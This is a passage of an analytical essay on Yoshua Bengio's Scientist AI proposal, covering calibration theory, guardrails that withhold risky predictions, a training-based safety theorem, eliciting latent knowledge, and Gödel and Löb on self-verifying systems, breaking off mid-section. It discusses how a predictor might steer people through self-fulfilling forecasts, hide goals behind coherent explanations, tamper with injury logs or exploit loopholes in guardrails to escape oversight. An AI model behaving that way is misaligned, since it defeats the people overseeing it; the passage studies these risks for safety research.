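The forecaster must then assign probability one to the gap between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast shrinking to zero as the test goes on. This holds whether the test counts all days, only days with forecasts near 30%, only Tuesdays, or any other selection that follows the rule.

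The proof starts from the day's surprise, which is the outcome minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected surprise is always zero, because otherwise the forecast would have been different. The surprises are therefore like winnings from a series of small bets that the forecaster regards as fair. Over enough bets of limited size, the forecaster should expect the average win to be very close to zero. Dawid's appendix makes this exact with a standard theorem about fair games, and the proof assumes nothing about how the weather actually behaves.

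Dawid illustrates an uncomfortable consequence of the theorem with a forecaster who gives a median for each day's highest temperature, a value that the real temperature should exceed half the time. Over a long period, 80% of the temperatures are above the median. Most people would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But a coherent forecaster has already taken all the previous misses into account, and so must treat each new day as a fair coin toss and the whole record as a coincidence. For 100 days, the chance that at least 80 temperatures would exceed the median by coincidence is less than one in a billion.

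Dawid found this hard to accept. He thought a sensible theory should not make people assign zero probability to something that could easily happen, and poor calibration is common. In a published comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee much. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. Kadane expected such a person to be surprised within days, but until then they would be as certain of their calibration as anyone else.

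Dawid thought the problem would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use such systems tentatively and change or discard them once their predictions clearly conflict with what happens. This seems right for the Scientist AI too, provided someone outside the system compares its answers with outcomes and has the authority to withdraw it.

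Applying the theorem to the Scientist AI also requires care because the theorem assumes feedback, whereas the predictor trains on a fixed data set and keeps no memory between questions. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who learns all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but that a forecaster without this feedback needs a further condition to expect it.

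Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.1 to all 100 mixtures in a family producing gas and 0.9 to none of them doing so. Its coherent answer for each mixture is then 0.1. But its own probabilities also imply that these 100 answers will be badly calibrated, since the proportion that produces gas will be either 0 or 1. Feedback on the first mixture would settle the other 99, but without it the predictor answers 0.1 every time. A committee that wants to rely on Dawid's theorem would have to include the earlier outcomes in each new question or retrain the predictor on them.

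### Belot's criticism

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks the theorem counts against the idea that rational people must be Bayesians. His argument starts from Oakes (1985), which showed that no forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence of events. Suppose it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. The forecaster will be too low on all the days with forecasts below one half and too high on all the others.

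*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) shows that such sequences are typical in at least one mathematical sense. Two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. One player tries to ruin the forecaster's calibration by always doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests. Whatever the other player has written, this player can keep adding days until the average error on the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days is at least 0.25, and can do this again on every later turn. Mathematicians call a set of sequences "meagre" if one player can always keep the final record out of it in a game like this, and they often treat meagre sets as negligible. The sequences on which any given forecaster stays calibrated therefore form a meagre set, even though a Bayesian forecaster gives that set a probability of one.

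In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance. One reply he considers is that the awkward sequences are like far-fetched sceptical scenarios, which everyone ignores. He answers that evidence can never expose the mistake in a sceptical scenario, whereas here observation eventually rules out every false hypothesis.

In reply, Elga (2016) points out in *Bayesian Humility* that the argument only works against Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without that rule, a person may coherently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry goes away if we consider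 a large but finite number of observations.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend a version of Elga's reply, but they also think many critics have misread Belot. On their reading, he needs to claim only that it is sometimes reasonable to give some probability to failing on a large set of sequences, not that everyone must. They mention a good reason not to make the stronger claim. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability one, but the set of sequences on which this happens is meagre. A set can therefore be "negligible" in Belot's sense without being improbable.

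I think this example greatly weakens the result as a prediction about real forecasters, since real events probably aren't arranged to make their forecasts fail. But Belot is still right that a Bayesian's certainty doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, so a predictor would be as certain of its long-run calibration on chemical accidents as on coin tosses.

### Two ways for the predictor to be wrong

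In the Montreal example, the weather process gave rain a probability of 0.30 (P\*), the ideal posterior was 0.22 (P_n) and the trained network returned 0.25 (Q). Error in the predictor's answer therefore has two possible sources, the computation gap between Q and P_n and the knowledge gap between P_n and P\*.

The predictor can partly estimate its own computation gap. Bengio and colleagues explain why using statements such as "P_n for rain is below 0.25". The prior and the data fix P_n exactly, so they determine whether this statement is true even though the weather is uncertain. Similarly, the millionth digit of pi is fixed whether or not anyone has computed it. If the predictor gives such a statement a probability of 0.8, its uncertainty comes from limited computation.

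They then show how to turn this into an interval. If Q is very probably within some margin δ of P_n, you can be confident that P_n lies between Q − δ and Q + δ. With a margin of 0.04, the answer of 0.25 for Montreal gives an interval from 0.21 to 0.29. This contains P_n but not the real probability of 0.30. With more computation, Q might move to 0.22 and the margin shrink to 0.01. The interval from 0.21 to 0.23 would be narrower and still contain P_n, but it would be further from the real probability of rain.

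The engineers also have to know how large the margin is. Bengio and colleagues assume that the computation gap shrinks as training goes on, but leave measuring it to future work. If the engineers asked the predictor for the margin, they would be relying on another of its answers. They could get some independent evidence from toy problems small enough to work out P_n exactly, although the margin might be larger on real problems.

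The assumption is also about the questions that usually come up. Bengio and colleagues say that after any finite amount of training there may be rare questions on which the predictor is overconfident, and they suggest wide intervals when safety is at stake. Searching through thousands of designs may make such questions come up more often. If an engineer picks the waste rule with the lowest predicted harm out of 1,000, the predictor is more likely to have underestimated that rule's harm than if the engineer had picked a rule at random.

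Computation can't close the knowledge gap. Suppose that describing the acid reaction takes 20 more bits than saying that nothing happens. Since each extra bit halves the prior, the reaction starts with odds of about one to a million. Suppose also that each relevant laboratory report is twice as probable if the reaction is real. Then it takes 20 reports to bring the odds to even. With no reports in the data, the odds stay where they started, even if the institute runs the network for a hundred years. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether P_n recognises the relevant hazards. Their safety theorem also measures harm by P_n.

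The predictor can partly detect its knowledge gap. A probability of 0.22 might be a weighted average of two theories of the Montreal weather, one giving 0.10 and the other 0.40, and the predictor could report that they disagree. It could also report that new data would probably improve its answer, as with the quick test. But it calculates all of this from the explanations it has and the weights it gives them. If it gives the acid reaction a weight of one in a million, it will also calculate that testing for it has almost no value.

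### Rejecting questions the predictor distrusts

Bengio's proposal to reject questions with unreliable answers should work much better for the computation gap than for the knowledge gap. He told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that a separately trained agent could learn to find questions that a guardrail answers incorrectly. If the system can identify where its answers are unreliable, its designers can train the agent to avoid those questions. He also expects the system to hedge when a description of harm has several possible meanings, which would probably lead to a rejection too.

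Suppose the institute's engineers submit 1,000 waste rules that the predictor rates as safe, of which 50 are dangerous. In 40 of these the network has approximated the posterior badly, and in the other 10 the relevant chemistry is missing from the world model. Suppose also that the system rejects 90% of the badly approximated cases and 10% of everything else. It then rejects 95 harmless rules and lets through 855 harmless rules and 13 dangerous ones, so the share of dangerous rules falls from 5% to 1.5%. But 9 of the 13 remaining dangerous rules involve missing chemistry, compared with 10 of the original 50. These numbers are invented, but they show how a filter like this can make a system much safer while leaving mostly the mistakes that the system's own confidence can't reveal.

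### How well language models estimate their own errors

Nobody has yet measured how well calibrated a full Scientist AI would be, but ordinary language models provide some evidence. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave models about 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got fewer than 4% of them right. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right, and it was above 70 percentage points for every model they reported.

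The way they chose the questions partly explains why this result seems so bad. They tried candidate questions on leading models and mostly kept the ones that the models got wrong. A model that is right nine times out of ten when it says 90% will still look badly overconfident if it is tested only on the cases it got wrong. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when something selects for a model's mistakes than of how reliable its confidence is on everyday questions. Selection for mistakes may be the more relevant case for the institute, because searching for the waste rule with the lowest predicted harm also selects for them.

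OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) comes closer to testing Bengio's proposal, because it compares two models on short factual questions that they could decline to answer. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The model that declined more often gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

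Later models may well do better, and neither of these models was trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Ignorance of the acid reaction may also be harder to detect than ignorance of an obscure fact. An unfamiliar name in a question could indicate that the model has seen too little about it. Nitric acid and organic solvents both appear in many documents, so a question about them would look familiar even if the data never described what happens when they mix.

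## What the Scientist AI safety theorem proves, and by whose probabilities

A committee that can't learn enough from a predictor's answers could instead examine how developers trained it. Bengio and colleagues take this approach in their 2026 paper, arguing that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that steers people towards a disaster if it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The argument doesn't rely on the predictor's answers about its own honesty, so if it works, it gives the committee independent grounds for trusting the predictor.

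### Training that ignores the effects of answers

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Something similar could happen with an AI predictor if its developers scored it on events that its answers can influence. A forecast that a solvent will run short might lead laboratories to hoard it and cause the shortage, and training would then reward the predictor for being right.

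Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. The developers fix the data set in advance and score the predictor on how closely its answers match P_n, the ideal posterior. The scoring, the updates and the choice of a final version must not depend on how the answers affect the world. The choice of a final version matters because if developers tried out ten versions for a month each and kept the one with the fewest errors, they would be selecting partly for forecasts that make themselves true. If the developers later learn what happened after an answer, they can add it to the data set for a later training run. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers, since these are facts about the world like any others.

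The mathematical version uses relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past alone and swap only futures the prior treats as equally probable. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled version alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that P_n has this symmetry. Relabelling changes neither the prior nor the data, which lie in the past, so it can't change what follows from them. Their example is a point that moves left or right along a line, where the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't draw the point towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 has to come with an equal pull towards −5 in the mirror-image position.

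A predictor could still draw the point towards zero without breaking the symmetry rule, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also concede that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from a system's answers. They expect developers to build it into the training objective, which outsiders could then inspect.

### Measuring the harm of a whole deployment

The guardrail described earlier withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by some threshold α. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

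A guardrail like this fails if Q, the trained predictor, gives low harm estimates on exactly the answers that would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore use P_n rather than Q to judge whether the guarded predictor is dangerous. People first choose a harmful event, H. The residual risk is how much the deployment raises the log-odds of H:

a_H(Q) = log-odds of H if the guarded predictor is deployed − log-odds of H if it never answers

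A predictor's residual risk is how much the log-odds of H rise if it is deployed behind its guardrail rather than never answering. Both log-odds come from P_n, and a decrease counts as zero. The predictor is "dangerous" if its residual risk is above A_safe, a limit that people set. Suppose P_n gives H a probability of 0.001 if the predictor never answers and 0.003 if it is deployed. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so this predictor would be dangerous if A_safe were 0.5. A_safe applies to everything the predictor releases, unlike the threshold α, which applies to a single answer.

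### The bound and its proof

The training loss is zero only if Q equals P_n, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into "loss bands", so that the predictors in a band are about equally far from P_n by this measure. They then define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random.
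- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is a few lines long, and an example with made-up numbers shows how it works. Suppose there are three bands, and that before training the dangerous shares are 1, 4 and 2 in a billion. R_shell is the largest of these, 4 in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the shares during training are at most 1, 4 and 2 in a million. If the network is in these bands with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at some step, its overall chance of being dangerous is at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.5 in a million. Whatever the probabilities, this chance can't exceed 4 in a million, which is C_bad × R_shell, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry. The proof applies the same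 reasoning to any number of bands, and assumes that training can't produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start.

The same proof would limit the chance of getting a predictor with any other property, such as unusually high forecasts of rain. The bound is useful only if its two factors are small. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the upper bound on the probability of danger would be 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

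The theorem goes further than the simpler argument that a fully trained predictor is safe because it matches P_n. Its bound also covers partly trained predictors, which matters because real training stops before the match is perfect, and a network might pass through a dangerous stage on the way.

### Why the two factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that a predictor couldn't cause with one ordinary mistake. To help an AI system escape human oversight, for example, a predictor would have to consistently underestimate harm on many particular questions. Most other errors that put a predictor equally far from P_n wouldn't help the system escape.

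The paper's example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. The harmful event is that 100 initially healthy users suffer severe psychological harm. Suppose that this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in total, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar calculation for the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of finding a winning line.

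Bengio and colleagues state that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the tiny number is a product of separate probabilities, so it does depend on independence. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 poorly understands how people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and therefore approves all 10,000 harmful replies. The share of dangerous predictors is then at least 10^−4, however small the product is. The same problem arises in Go, where random choices would rarely produce good moves throughout a game but a fairly short program can.

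An appendix gives a more careful argument based on geometry. Suppose a predictor answers a trillion questions and the harm depends on errors in 10,000 particular directions. If its errors are equally likely to point in any direction, on average only one part in 100 million of their total squared size will lie in the harmful directions, and a large share is extremely unlikely to. Bengio and colleagues point out that this advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little change in their loss.

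They expect C_bad to be modest because the training process has no signal pointing towards harmful outcomes. Any concentration of dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that does guide training, such as the gradients used to update the network. They suggest checking whether the features that guide training can be used to identify which predictors in a band are dangerous.

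This seems like a good reason to doubt that training would search for a harmful plan, but a weaker reason to expect few coordinated errors. Suppose the data contain thousands of sales brochures that describe solvents as harmless. A half-trained network might learn to repeat this before it learns how much to discount brochures. It would then assign lower probabilities to harm than P_n does on many questions at once, without having been rewarded for any consequence.

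### Dangerous according to P_n

The prior and the data determine P_n, so the trained predictor, Q, can't pass the theorem's test merely by giving itself a low harm estimate. This improves on the engineers' earlier method of asking the predictor to rate its own accuracy. But P_n is also Q's training target, so the test will miss any hazard that P_n leaves out.

Suppose the institute defines H as a serious injury from a burst waste container within a year. If the predictor never answers, the real probability of H is 0.001. If it is deployed, it releases the rule under which the robots combine half-empty containers, and the real probability rises to 0.2. The data contain nothing about the acid reaction, so the probability of H under P_n is at most 0.0011 whatever the predictor releases.

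| Source of the probabilities | If it never answers | If deployed | Increase in log-odds | Compared with a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_n, the ideal posterior | 0.001 | At most 0.0011 | At most 0.1 | Within the limit |
| P\*, the real process | 0.001 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 11 times the limit |

No predictor counts as dangerous in this case. R_shell is zero, and the theorem correctly gives a zero probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor, even though deploying a predictor creates a 20% chance of a serious injury. If a network happened to estimate the risk at 0.2, training would push its estimate back towards the target of 0.0011.

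Bengio and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they explicitly exclude honest mistakes due to missing data or limited computing power. Using P_n also has an advantage for them. Machine-learning systems often do well in training and badly in use, but if P_n is the standard in both, the remaining problem is bringing Q close enough to P_n.

### The extra assumption about the guardrail

The full safety argument also needs an assumption that Bengio and colleagues call guardrail adequacy, a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe. It requires even a perfectly trained predictor to be safe enough, as measured by P_n, when deployed behind the guardrail. This doesn't follow from the rule for single answers, because small risks can add up. If each of 500 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases simply add, the total increase is 5. That raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.13, although no single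 answer came near a threshold of, say, 0.1.

Designers could set a limit on the risk of the whole deployment and divide it among the answers. With a limit of 0.5 and 500 answers, each answer could have a risk of up to 0.001. Bengio and colleagues mention this possibility but leave the details to future work, partly because somebody would still have to show how the risks of separate answers combine.

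They describe the accuracy of Q and the adequacy of the guardrail as the "irreducible burden" of their safety argument. Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely instead on a simpler result, that the deployed system becomes safe in the limit as Q approaches P_n. That result doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell, but it still requires a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe.

This assumption reintroduces the circularity. In the waste example, a_H(P_n) is at most 0.1, so the guardrail is adequate by the paper's definition, but the committee would need to know whether it is adequate under P\*. Querying Q wouldn't help, because a well-trained Q returns roughly what P_n implies.

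### Why a small R_shell is easier to refute than to certify

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers could train many networks, see which loss bands they end up in, and search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many in a narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the paper acknowledges that finding none can't certify that claim.

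Part of the problem is the number of samples needed. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion predictors in a given band are dangerous, you would need to draw about 3 billion at random from it and find none dangerous. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and a clean result in one band is weak evidence about the others.

Drawing the right samples is also difficult. R_shell describes random networks before training, but trained predictors end up in low-loss bands, where random networks almost never land. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling these bands with methods physicists use for rare states. Red-teaming can find individual failures, but it doesn't show how common they are, because red-teamers deliberately look for bad cases.

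Then somebody has to decide whether each sampled predictor is dangerous, which by definition requires P_n. Researchers can calculate P_n on a toy problem, but on a real one they would need an approximation, and the obvious candidate is another predictor trained on the same data. A chemist might flag a predictor for missing the acid reaction, but if P_n misses it too, the predictor wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem. Her finding would still be useful to the institute, but much less useful for testing R_shell.

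Bengio and colleagues conclude that positive certification needs either sampling that properly represents the bands or a structural argument of the kind they sketch. They offer the structural argument as a conjecture and haven't yet established it for any specific harm.

### Earlier bounds on the real risk

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper from the same programme, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to put an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory of the world. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the others outvote that person, an average of their opinions could hide a serious danger. But the real risk can't be higher than the most pessimistic member's estimate, so the committee can act on that estimate instead.

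Not every theory is equally plausible, so the paper limits the pessimism to theories that still have a reasonable amount of weight. Suppose there are three theories about a waste rule:

| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| A little gas forms | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| A violent reaction occurs | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is about 0.005, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would allow the rule. The cautious guardrail considers the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of it and all the theories above it. With a fraction of 0.005, the guardrail keeps all three theories, uses the highest estimate, 0.2, and blocks the rule. With a fraction of 0.02, it drops the violent-reaction theory but still blocks the rule, because the highest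 remaining estimate, 0.05, is above the limit.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this works with probability at least 1 − δ if the fraction is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. The result holds even if the data aren't independent samples, but the true theory must have been on the list with a prior above zero. In the report's earlier example, the acid reaction had a prior of about one in a million, so 95% confidence would require a fraction below 5 in 100 million. With a fraction that small, the guardrail also has to consider many strange theories, some of which will predict harm from almost anything. Nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, since that would require knowing which theory is true.

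Bengio and colleagues showed that this caution can reduce reward, using a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward is above a threshold, a bomb goes off and the game ends. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guardrail setting. With a very small fraction, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a fraction close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the weighted average, sometimes a bit better and sometimes worse.

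The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true probabilities, which a real guardrail wouldn't have. With a limit of 0.1 per action, even this one allowed many explosions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is about 93%. This is the same problem as with the 500 answers above, and it occurs even when the probabilities are correct. The game also gave the agent a list of 1,024 possible reward patterns that always included the true one, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when the true pattern is missing.

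The 2026 paper also assumes that the space of possible models contains a correct one. Bengio and colleagues defend this by allowing any theory that a computer program can express. The truth then plausibly has some prior weight, but that weight could be tiny. In the case of the missing acid reaction, the 2024 bound still applies to the real risk, but the guardrail may have to reject nearly everything. The 2026 bound allows a more useful system, but it measures the system's harm using a posterior that may give the reaction almost no weight.

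### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answers

The opposite problem is that the network has learned the reaction but its answers don't reflect it. AI safety researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in a 2021 report. Suppose a network's internal calculations distinguish safe mixtures from dangerous ones, but its training examples were labelled by people who couldn't tell the difference. The network may learn to answer as those people would. Checking its answers against their labels wouldn't reveal this, because answering as they would and answering from its own calculations match the labelled examples equally well.

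The Scientist AI's designers try to reduce this problem by having the predictor explain its data with statements in ordinary language. If the data record that somebody called a waste mixture safe, one possible cause must be that the mixture is safe. A separate component, the Explainer, proposes such statements, and Q gives each one a probability. The final answer depends on these probabilities, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the training loss.

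Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that safety doesn't require a complete solution. The predictor in effect sorts statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be right, though it might still return "unknown" for something it could have worked out. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to block an action. For uncertain events such as future accidents, the statement has to be about whether P_n's probability of harm is below some limit. A confident answer can then be correct about P_n's probability even if that probability is a poor estimate of the flask's actual risk.

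When an audience member asked which part of the plan could prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of these statements would drift during training, so that "the mixture is safe" came to mean something else. He suggested tests that compare the predictor's use of language with an ordinary language model's. Such tests would provide some evidence from outside the predictor, but they would be less useful if both systems had learned the same misunderstanding.

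In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could contain information that is never expressed in words. Part of the network might even pursue a goal while producing coherent explanations. They reply that such a part would either show up in the explanations or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, which the theorem covers. This reply is therefore only as strong as the argument that R_shell and C_bad are small.

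Critics have argued in online discussions that nearly all of the difficulty lies in ELK, because even with a perfect method of weighting hypotheses, people can't tell which ones imply harm unless they understand what the hypotheses predict. Defenders answer that the predictor could keep many interpretations of "harm" and block an action if it counts as harmful under any plausible one. The critics doubt that this would allow many actions, since the interpretation "harm occurs whenever people don't understand what is going on" would fit the data quite well. Some also expect that training a handful of ordinary networks and comparing their answers would give most of the same benefit.

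Bengio and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2024. Suppose one theory predicts when an injury happens and another predicts when the institute's log records an injury. Both theories fit the data equally well as long as the log is accurate, but if it fails, the new data will fit the theory about the log better. They suggest considering both theories and counting tampering with the log as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail might prevent the first failure. They list overcaution as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent learns to find loopholes in the guardrail's estimates.

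### Other criticism, and what the committee still has to find out

Another common objection is that predicting isn't different enough from acting. A system that only rates chess moves is playing chess as soon as somebody makes its highest-rated move. The best reply is that the theorem's argument is about how training selects the ratings. Training that rewards accuracy on a fixed set of positions doesn't favor ratings that help the system gain influence over the person moving the pieces. This reply addresses hidden goals in the rater, but it doesn't show that every plan someone assembles from the ratings is safe.

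Wiblin, introducing his interview with Bengio, mentions critics who think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter. Bengio responded mostly by discussing the stakes, arguing that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and that it would be foolish to rely only on patching current systems. He also told Wiblin that the guarantee covers only harm an AI causes because of goals nobody chose, and that people could still misuse an AI. The 2026 paper leaves out several other cases, including groups of interacting predictors and a prior or data set that someone deliberately designed to produce harmful answers.

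If the safety committee accepts all of the paper's assumptions about training, it has a reason to think that the predictor isn't steering the institute towards a disaster, and it doesn't have to ask the predictor about its intentions. People can gather some of the evidence by inspecting the data and training code for signals that reward consequences. This removes the part of the circularity that comes from relying on the predictor's word for its own honesty, to the extent that R_shell and C_bad are small.

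The theorem moves the remaining circularity from Q to P_n. The committee still needs to know whether the prior and the data give enough weight to the ways the laboratory could hurt someone, and more computing power won't settle this. A chemist who knows what nitric acid does to solvents could quickly answer the question, and the theorem gives the committee no reason to skip consulting one.

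## What logic says about systems that vouch for themselves

In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert faced a similar problem. He wanted to use only simple reasoning that nobody doubted to prove that the strongest methods in mathematics never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a theorem that seems to rule this out. People often cite the theorem when discussing whether an AI system could check itself, and it is relevant, but it shows less than many of them think.

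### Gödel's second theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A system for arithmetic only has statements about numbers, but Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. The statement "No number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1" is therefore about numbers, and it is true exactly when the system is consistent.

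Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a formal system T can't prove its own consistency if it meets these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in detail:

- A computer can check whether something is an axiom of T.
- T contains a certain amount of arithmetic, including addition, multiplication and a limited form of induction.
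- T is consistent.
- The statement of consistency uses a normal definition of "provable" (the three requirements for this are listed below, under Löb's theorem).

The last condition matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a different notion of provability, under which a proof of a statement counts only if no proof of the statement's negation has a smaller code number. T has a short proof that 0 = 1 is false, so any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number doesn't count, and T can check the smaller numbers one by one. T can therefore prove that it is "consistent" in Rosser's sense. That proof gives no evidence about whether T contains a contradiction, because Rosser's definition ignores most of the proofs that would reveal one.

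Some theories fall outside the theorem because they are too weak, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving T's consistency by other means. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic can't prove. People who doubt arithmetic may doubt Gentzen's principle too, but they can examine it separately.

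### Why a self-proof would be worthless anyway

Even if Gödel had been wrong and a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to trust the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. For example, if a theory proves both "the tank is full" and "the tank is not full", it can use the first to prove "the tank is full or the Moon is made of cheese". From that and "the tank is not full", it can prove that the Moon is made of cheese. The same two steps work for any other statement.

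By Gödel's theorem, among systems that meet its other conditions, consistent ones never prove their own consistency and inconsistent ones always do. Such a proof therefore shows that the system is inconsistent. Its likelihood ratio is 0, compared with 1.02 for the predictor that called itself reliable.

Something close to this happened to Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science. In July 1932 he suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness results wouldn't apply to his new logical system. His students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

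Gödel's theorem upset people, even though self-proofs are worthless, because it also ruled out the kind of proof Hilbert wanted. He had planned to use a weak, trusted theory to prove the consistency of a strong one, which would have been good evidence. But a strong theory can prove everything that a weak part of it can, so if the whole theory can't prove its own consistency, the part can't prove the whole theory's consistency either.

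Consistency is also a much weaker property than truth. A consistent theory T can't prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" produces a theory that is still consistent, even though the axiom is false. The new theory also proves that it is itself inconsistent, so the unfavorable statements a theory proves about itself can be false too.

### Löb's theorem

To rely on a theory T, people need to know that what it proves is true. For a single statement A, this means "if T proves A, then A", which logicians write as Prov(A) → A and call a reflection principle. Löb's theorem (1955) states that T proves Prov(A) → A if and only if T proves A.

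Löb's theorem requires provability in T to meet three conditions:

1. If T proves A, then T also proves that T proves A.
2. T can prove this fact about itself, so it proves "if T proves A, then T proves that T proves A".
3. T proves that if it proves both "if A, then B" and A, then it proves B.

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the waste rule is safe." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds and its condition is met, so the waste rule is safe. This shows that if the sentence is true, the waste rule is safe. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and the waste rule is safe. You could use the same reasoning to prove anything, so something has gone wrong.

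Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in T". Gödel's coding makes it possible to build a sentence L that T proves to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Now suppose that T proves the reflection principle for A:

1. If T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then A", because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L. Putting this together with step 1, T proves A.
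3. So if T proves L, then T proves A. Conditions 2 and 3 let T carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves A, then A". Combined with step 3, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then A".
5. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves that it proves L and, by step 4, it proves A.

Only step 4 uses the reflection principle. The paradox doesn't need a separate assumption there because "if A is true, then A" is obvious. But T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it can also prove A. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but it also proves that 2 + 2 = 4 without the condition.

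Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is "0 = 1". The reflection principle then amounts to the statement that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

Löb was answering a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence H that states its own provability. H is equivalent to Prov(H), so T can prove Prov(H) → H, and by Löb's theorem T proves H. H is therefore true, but we learn from it only that it is provable.

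### An agent that wants to approve its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this could mean for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that could replace itself with a better version that kept the same standards and could do the same in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Suppose that the institute's laboratory agent uses a theory T and acts only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers installing a faster successor with the same theory and the same rule. It can't work out everything the successor will do, since there would be little point in a faster successor if it could. So it has to reason in general terms:

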